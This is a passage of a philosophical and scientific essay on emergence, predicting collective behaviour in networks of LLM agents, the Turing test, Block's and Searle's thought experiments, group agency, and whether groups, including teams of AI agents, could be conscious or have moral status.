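The revision also leaves out the number of states, which Hoel once thought important. In 2016, he compared a switch that turns a light on or off with a dial that sets 256 levels of brightness. The switch has 1 bit of effective information and the dial has 8, but both get the maximum score of 1 under the new method. Hoel says that researchers who want one detailed description can bring the number of states back into the calculation.

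The old theory selected a single best level, but in the new one several levels can contribute. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the calculation to every possible way of grouping a system's states. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and most of these groupings are useless, so a higher level is not automatically better. In a system with six states, for example, the detailed description scored 0.63. Grouping the states into the right pairs raised the score to 0.84, while a different grouping with the same number of groups lowered it to 0.13.

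If each state of a system leads to exactly one next state, and no two states lead to the same one, the detailed description already has a perfect score, so no grouping can improve it. Hoel leaves open whether the lowest level of physics is like this. For neurons and ants the question hardly matters, because any realistic model of them contains noise. A bigger practical problem, according to *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), is that researchers rarely know both the detailed rules of a system and the right way to group its states.

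This survey also reports the philosopher Dewhurst's view that Hoel's theory is about causal explanation and not "genuinely novel causal powers". That seems right, because the merged description never carries more information when the probabilities match. The theory is most useful for making the point about the quorum precise, since it measures how much irrelevant detail a good description of the whole can leave out.

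### Predicting a population from one agent

AI agents make it possible to test how much of a group's behaviour follows from its units, because researchers can put the same agent in the same situation hundreds of times. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tests this in simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all using the small language model Mistral 7B. Each agent saw a political post and how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, then answered yes or no to sharing it. A few agents shared the post at the start. The others decided again each time another account they followed shared it, until no more agents did.

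To predict the result, Baumann and Starnini measured one agent's response f(m, k), the probability that it shares a post when m of its k contacts have done so. They queried the model 200 times for each combination of m and k, with up to 155 contacts, or about two million times per post. The response depended on the number of contacts who had shared the post as well as the proportion. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of its three contacts had shared a post, an agent shared the one about the right to own a gun 82% of the time, but each of the other three at most 23% of the time.

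Since an agent decides again each time the number of sharing contacts rises, its chance of having shared by the time m contacts have done so is:

$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{m'=1}^{m}\big(1 - f(m',k)\big)$$

For example, if an agent has a 10% chance of sharing a post after one contact shares it and, if it hasn't shared by then, a 30% chance after a second contact does, the chance that it has shared after both is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%. Baumann and Starnini put these values into an existing theory of how behaviour spreads through networks. The theory uses the distribution of contacts to calculate what fraction of agents will eventually join in, without following each agent. Its predictions were close to the full simulations, including how many agents had to share a post at the start for it to take off. Two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

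Simpler measurements failed. In one test, Baumann and Starnini averaged the response over different numbers of contacts, so that only the proportion mattered. On networks with a few very well-connected agents, this average predicted that posts would take off from almost nothing, but in the full simulations about 6% to 15% of the agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach half the network. The average gave every number of contacts the same weight, so the responses of the 11% of agents with ten or more contacts made up 94% of it.

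Using the response from a single large group didn't work either. De Marzo and colleagues could describe their agents with one number for each group size because every agent saw all the others. On a network, agents are in different situations, so the measurements have to cover each of them.

The full measurement succeeded using only the agents' responses, the network and the rule for updating, which is evidence against any mysterious property of the group. The average spread of a post doesn't meet Bedau's definition of weak emergence, since the theory can calculate it without a simulation. Near the point where posts take off, however, small differences and chance have large effects, so predicting exactly which agents will share a post in a particular run may require a simulation. The same group can therefore have some properties that are weakly emergent and others that are not.

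This success does not make the collective level redundant. The same agents with the same responses produced little spread on one network and wide spread on another, and testing a single agent could not reveal which network it belonged to. The theory also works only because a table of probabilities can replace a model with billions of weights. This coarse-graining of the unit makes it possible to describe the whole simply, by the point at which posts take off.

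The experiment made prediction easier by using one model, one prompt, four posts, artificial networks and agents with no memory. Baumann and Starnini point out that the close match was to be expected, because the agents could respond only to what the experiment measured. Real agents may also remember earlier exchanges, read what their contacts wrote and respond differently depending on who wrote it.

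Each of these makes the table of responses much larger. For an agent with 20 contacts, measuring the response to every possible number of sharing contacts takes 20 × 200, or 4,000 queries per post. If it also matters which contacts have shared, there are more than a million combinations, which would take over 200 million queries to measure. Adding memory and the content of messages makes a complete table impossible. Researchers could still look for a few variables that predict most of an agent's behaviour, but if they find none, they will have to run the whole group to see what it does.

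## If a group behaves intelligently, is the group itself intelligent?

A few variables that describe a whole group can be the best explanation of what it does, but this doesn't make the group intelligent. For example, the number of early sharers a post needs to take off predicts a lot about a group of a thousand AI agents, but nobody would conclude from this that the group has a mind. It is harder to say whether a group that solves problems or holds a conversation is intelligent. The answer depends on whether intelligence is only a matter of what a system does, or also of how it does it.

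### Judging by behaviour

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. In the version most people now use, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably identify it. The result depends only on the typed messages, so a committee or an ant colony could take the machine's place, and having many parts would not disqualify it.

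Turing predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a forecast, though people sometimes treat it as the pass mark. Machines reached it about 25 years late. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games. When they told GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators took it for the human in 73% of its games. Without that persona, the figure was 36%.

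The experiment also gives a reason to think that a short conversation is a poor way to detect intelligence when the interrogator isn't looking for it. Interrogators judged ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picks out key words and returns stock replies, to be human in 23% of its games. Most interrogators made small talk, and they explained their verdicts by style and flow far more often than by knowledge or reasoning.

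### A machine that looks up every reply

One could fix this by dropping the interrogator and defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine to show that even this definition fails. A huge team of programmers lists every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep that side consistent, they might have it reply as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person types another sentence, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and it continues this way for the whole hour.

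The machine would never give a foolish answer, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every reply in advance. If he is right, two systems could behave in exactly the same way although only one is intelligent, so whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is. If someone's definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one.

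Block's reply counts against defining intelligence as behaviour, but behaviour is still very good evidence of intelligence in the real world. Aaronson explains why in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). A table of every possible conversation cannot fit in the universe, so any real program that converses well must be far more compact, and the natural explanation is that it represents concepts, learns and reasons. A language model with a trillion weights cannot store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations either. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, which does not give the answer to 13 × 12. A system that gets new cases right must be doing something besides looking them up. But it could still rely on many shallow tricks, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes that researchers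 have to study how the models work inside.

Another of Block's examples is more relevant to groups. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Jones is certain to get two draws, or a win and a loss, without knowing anything about strategy.

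A company can succeed by forwarding every hard question to one brilliant engineer, and a team of AI agents can succeed by having a single model write all the answers. In both cases the intelligence belongs to one member, even though the group looks intelligent from outside. Requiring a group to outperform its best member helps rule out such cases.

Block thinks a system can be intelligent without working as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but whose minds process information quite differently, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. A group could therefore be intelligent without resembling a brain. Block admits he can't say exactly what kind of processing intelligence requires, but suggests it may involve applying general principles of learning and problem-solving, which his machine never does.

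### The room and the ant colony

The philosopher John Searle published a similar thought experiment in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People pass him questions in Chinese. He uses the rules to match the shapes of the characters and passes out answers that Chinese speakers find fluent, but he has no idea what the questions or answers mean. Searle concluded that a computer cannot understand a language merely by running a program, since the man does everything the computer does. According to *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024), Block saw the resemblance to his own machine but disagreed with Searle's conclusions.

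The most common answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system. The whole system, including the rules and his notes, may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Searle's original argument infers that the whole room doesn't understand Chinese because the man inside it doesn't. The same reasoning would show that nobody understands Chinese, because no neuron does. The version in which the man memorises the rules avoids this mistake, but it assumes that he must understand whatever any system inside his head understands. If he has just answered questions about a story in Chinese, he can't say in English what the story was about, but when asked in Chinese he can use the rules to produce a good summary.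 He seems to have two sets of abilities that are barely connected, so his own failure to understand Chinese may not settle whether the other set amounts to understanding.

People can also easily imagine the room as much too small. A language model with 100 billion weights does about 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word or part of a word. At one operation a second, the man would need more than 6,000 years for each one. People's sense that nothing in the room could understand is not very reliable for a system that large. So Searle hasn't shown that the room lacks understanding, though none of this proves that it understands.

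Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) describes a fictional ant colony, Aunt Hillary, who understands conversations that none of her ants can follow. Her friend, an anteater, draws trails on the ground with a stick, the ants change their own trails in response, and he reads the result as her answer. The ants are terrified of him, though the colony enjoys his visits. The same ants once formed a colony with a quite different personality, but a storm scattered them and they came together again as Aunt Hillary.

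The story makes the systems reply easier to accept by showing that a whole and its parts could have different knowledge, and even different wishes, without contradiction. It is not evidence that a real colony could be like this, because Hofstadter assumes that trails could carry a conversation. The trail on a bridge records little more than how many ants have passed.

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker accuse many neuroscientists of the opposite mistake, attributing to a part what belongs only to the whole. They argue that people see, believe and decide, and need brains to do so, but that brains themselves do none of these things, just as a clock's spring does not tell the time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that scientists attribute only simplified versions of mental abilities to the parts. Minsky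 treated his agent Find this way, giving it the ability to locate blocks but no other knowledge of them.

This charge doesn't apply directly to someone who calls a company clever, because that person attributes a property of the parts to the whole. That can also be a mistake, since a team whose players each weigh 80 kilograms doesn't itself weigh 80 kilograms. But it isn't always a mistake, because a team of experienced players is an experienced team.

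Bennett and Hacker's underlying reason is more relevant to groups. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, they hold that words such as "thinks" make sense only for human beings and things that behave enough like them. A brain does nothing that looks like deciding, but a company compares offers, signs contracts and changes its plans when they fail. By this criterion, it makes sense to say that a company has decided something, but probably not that it is in pain, because it never does anything like wincing.

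### Groups with views of their own

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have tried to say exactly which groups are agents. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List says an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. A company that reads a report of falling sales, has a target for the year and cuts its prices appears to meet all three conditions.

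People who happen to be on the same street don't meet the conditions. Nor do workers on strike, in List's view, since what each worker wants can explain the strike. A thermostat can meet the conditions, because it registers one temperature, aims at another and switches on the heating. But *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2015) argues that there is no point in calling it an agent when a simple mechanical explanation works better. Economists' best theories of firms, by contrast, treat firms as having goals. List thinks that if scientists cannot explain a firm's behaviour without assuming it has goals, they have a provisional reason to believe that it does.

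By these standards, the two million agents on Moltbook are not a group agent, since nothing they did requires us to assume a common goal. Cursor's team is a better candidate, because it had a goal, a shared list of remaining tasks, and workers who acted on the list.

A group's beliefs can't always be just a summary of what most members believe, and List and Pettit (2002) show why in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. Suppose three judges have to decide whether someone is liable for breaking a contract. Under the law, the person is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the person's behaviour breached it.

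| | Was there a valid contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the person liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma. If the court votes directly on liability, it finds the person not liable but cannot give reasons that a majority supports. If it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, it finds the person liable although two of its three judges disagree.

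Now suppose that Judge 2 had agreed with Judge 1 about everything. The votes on liability would still be two against and one in favour. But the majority would deny the breach, so a court that votes on the premises would find the person not liable. The court's view on liability therefore doesn't depend only on its members' views on liability. It can even be a view that no member holds. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees all vote against giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device, yet a majority accepts each of the three premises that together justify giving it up.

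The problem goes beyond majority voting. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can do all of the following: accept any combination of members' views as long as each member is consistent, give every member equal weight, decide every question by the same rule using only the members' views on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group views. To be consistent, a group has to give up one of the other conditions. Usually it lets its answer to one question depend on its answers to others. For example, a political party that promised lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June can't decide on other spending in September simply by asking its members what they would like.

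This is good evidence that a group can reason in a way that no simple summary of its members' opinions captures. But anyone who knows all the judges' votes and the procedure can work out the result, so there is nothing mysterious about it. It also hardly shows intelligence, because a spreadsheet could compute the court's conclusion from the votes on the premises.

Members may also foresee the result and change their votes. If Judge 1 is determined that the person should not be held liable, he can vote against his own opinion and deny that there was a contract. Two judges then reject that premise, so the court finds the person not liable. One judge's plan explains the court's view better than any attitude of the court does. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tested the dilemma by examining how much weight a court's reasons carry as precedents, and found no break between the court's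 attitudes and those of its members. The dilemma shows that a group's views can differ from its members' views, but it is less clear how often this happens in practice.

### Selves of different sizes

In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin proposed another way to draw the boundary of an agent. He identified a self by its goals and measured it by how far they extend in space and time. A bacterium's goal of finding more sugar extends a few minutes ahead and a tiny fraction of a millimetre around it. A dog's goals may cover its territory and the rest of the day, and a person can work for something that will happen on another continent after their death.

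Levin applies this to cells. A single cell keeps its own chemistry within limits, but when a salamander loses a leg, its cells build a new one and stop when it has the right shape. No single cell has a leg as its goal, so Levin treats the connected cells as a larger self. He sees cancer as the reverse process, in which cells that lose contact with their neighbours go back to pursuing their own small goals and treat the rest of the body as their surroundings.

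The proposal lets researchers compare cells, colonies and companies on one scale without deciding in advance which of them have minds. The main objection is that it counts too many things as cognitive. A thermostat has a goal, so under the proposal it would be a very small self. But if a thermostat keeps a warehouse frozen for fifty years, its goal seems to cover more space and time than anything a dog wants.

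Levin could reply that the thermostat only compares the present temperature with a fixed number, so its goal doesn't extend over fifty years. That seems right, but it means the size of a goal depends on what the system represents, not only on what it achieves. Behaviour alone would then, again, not be enough, as Block argued. Levin also thinks the test of any such description is whether it helps people predict and control the system, which is close to List's reason for leaving thermostats out.

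For groups of AI agents, it matters whether any one agent already has the group's goal. Cursor's team of agents was building a whole browser, and each worker had a single task, but people had given the planners the goal of building the whole browser. The team's goal was therefore larger than those of most of its members, but no larger than the planners' goal. The salamander's leg is different because no cell has the leg as its goal.

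### Could a group be conscious?

A group could be intelligent, in the sense of succeeding at many tasks, without having any experiences. Turing thought we could discuss thinking without first solving the mystery of consciousness. He argued that we can't observe other people's experiences, so we rely on a "polite convention" that everyone thinks. The convention is reasonable for people because they are built alike, but that reason doesn't apply to a company or a colony.

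In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block imagined giving each of the billion people of China a two-way radio and having them act as neurons, sending signals to one another and to an artificial body. Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal role, so anything with the right organisation has a mind. It therefore implies that the nation would have a mind and could feel pain. Block found this very hard to believe and considered it a reason to doubt functionalism.

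*If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel, 2014; published in a journal in 2015) challenges this kind of doubt. Schwitzgebel argues that materialists, who think people are conscious because of how their matter is organised, should also accept that aliens with very different bodies could be conscious. He describes mammoth-like visitors who make friends, hold political office and love Shakespeare, but whose heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons. If such a creature is conscious, then a conscious being can have gaps between its parts. Consciousness doesn't require great intelligence either, since rabbits are conscious.

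The United States is then a candidate for consciousness. It responds to its environment, pursues goals, monitors itself and issues reports about its own condition. Schwitzgebel doesn't insist that it is conscious. He wrote in *New Paper in Draft* (2012) that one could instead reject materialism, look for a principled reason to exclude the country, or conclude that this style of metaphysics isn't trustworthy.

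The step from the insects to the country looks weakest. The alien can discuss Shakespeare although none of the insects inside it has heard of him, so the conversation must come from how they interact. But when the United States reports on its economy, the report is the work of economists who already understand it. Much of the country's apparently conscious behaviour therefore comes from what individual members already understand, as Jones's good moves came from the grandmasters.

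List (2015) accepts that organisations can be aware of things in one sense. The FBI, for example, can hold a piece of information, report it and act on it. But he doubts that the FBI has conscious experience. His argument relies on neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which is still controversial. The theory ties consciousness to how strongly a system's parts combine information into a whole. The outer part of a mammal's brain has massive, fast feedback between its parts, and List sees nothing comparable in companies or ordinary computers. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that List rejects group consciousness too quickly, because a group could in principle combine information as strongly as consciousness may require.

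Some theories rule out group consciousness in a different way, by denying that a conscious whole can have conscious parts. Putnam stipulated that nothing that feels pain consists of parts that can each feel pain, to exclude swarms of bees. Block replied with another thought experiment, in which tiny conscious creatures enter your brain and each take over the work of one neuron. You would behave exactly as before and insist that you were conscious, but on Putnam's principle you would no longer be conscious.

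Tononi holds that when one integrated system is inside another, only the one that integrates the most information is conscious. Two people who talk exchange far less information than either brain integrates, so on this view each person is conscious but the pair is not. Schwitzgebel objects that in a sufficiently complicated election, one extra postal vote could push the information integrated by the election just above that of a human brain. Every voter would then lose consciousness, without any change in what they said or did.

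In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, Kammerer (2015) offers a narrower principle, which rules out consciousness in a group only if its conscious members stand in a certain functional relation to the whole group. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016) that the principle is ad hoc, that it makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members, and that it may not rule out consciousness in all existing groups.

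All these principles have the strange consequence that the less conscious a group's members are, the more easily the group qualifies as conscious. Putnam's principle rules out pain in a company of people, but not in a group of AI agents that each feel nothing. This makes the principles look more like ways to avoid an unwelcome conclusion than discoveries about consciousness. Weak integration would be a more promising reason to doubt that a group is conscious, because it concerns how the group itself works.

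### What follows for moral status

List (2021) argues that something can have rights for its own sake only if it is conscious or has the potential to be. If so, no amount of intelligence alone gives a group such rights. A university can own buildings, sign contracts and sue people, but it has these legal powers because they are useful to society. If a government took them away, it might wrong the students and staff, but it would not wrong the university itself.

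A group can still deserve blame. List thinks an agent is fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgements about its choices, has the information it needs to make them, and controls what it does. A company with working procedures for these things could qualify even if it has no conscious experiences. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran the ferry, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List would hold the company itself responsible, as well as individuals.

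The people who run, authorise or design a group are still responsible for their part in what it does, and List says the same about AI systems. He would let an AI system make high-stakes decisions only if it meets the conditions for responsibility itself or if a legal representative takes full responsibility for it. The team whose program missed so many sepsis patients would need such a representative, unless someone could show that the team was capable of moral judgement.

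On List's view, the skill of a team of AI agents is irrelevant to whether shutting it down would wrong the team itself. If the individual agents had experiences, shutting them down could wrong each of them, even if they had never worked together. The team would be an additional victim only if it had experiences beyond those of its members, as Schwitzgebel thinks the United States might.
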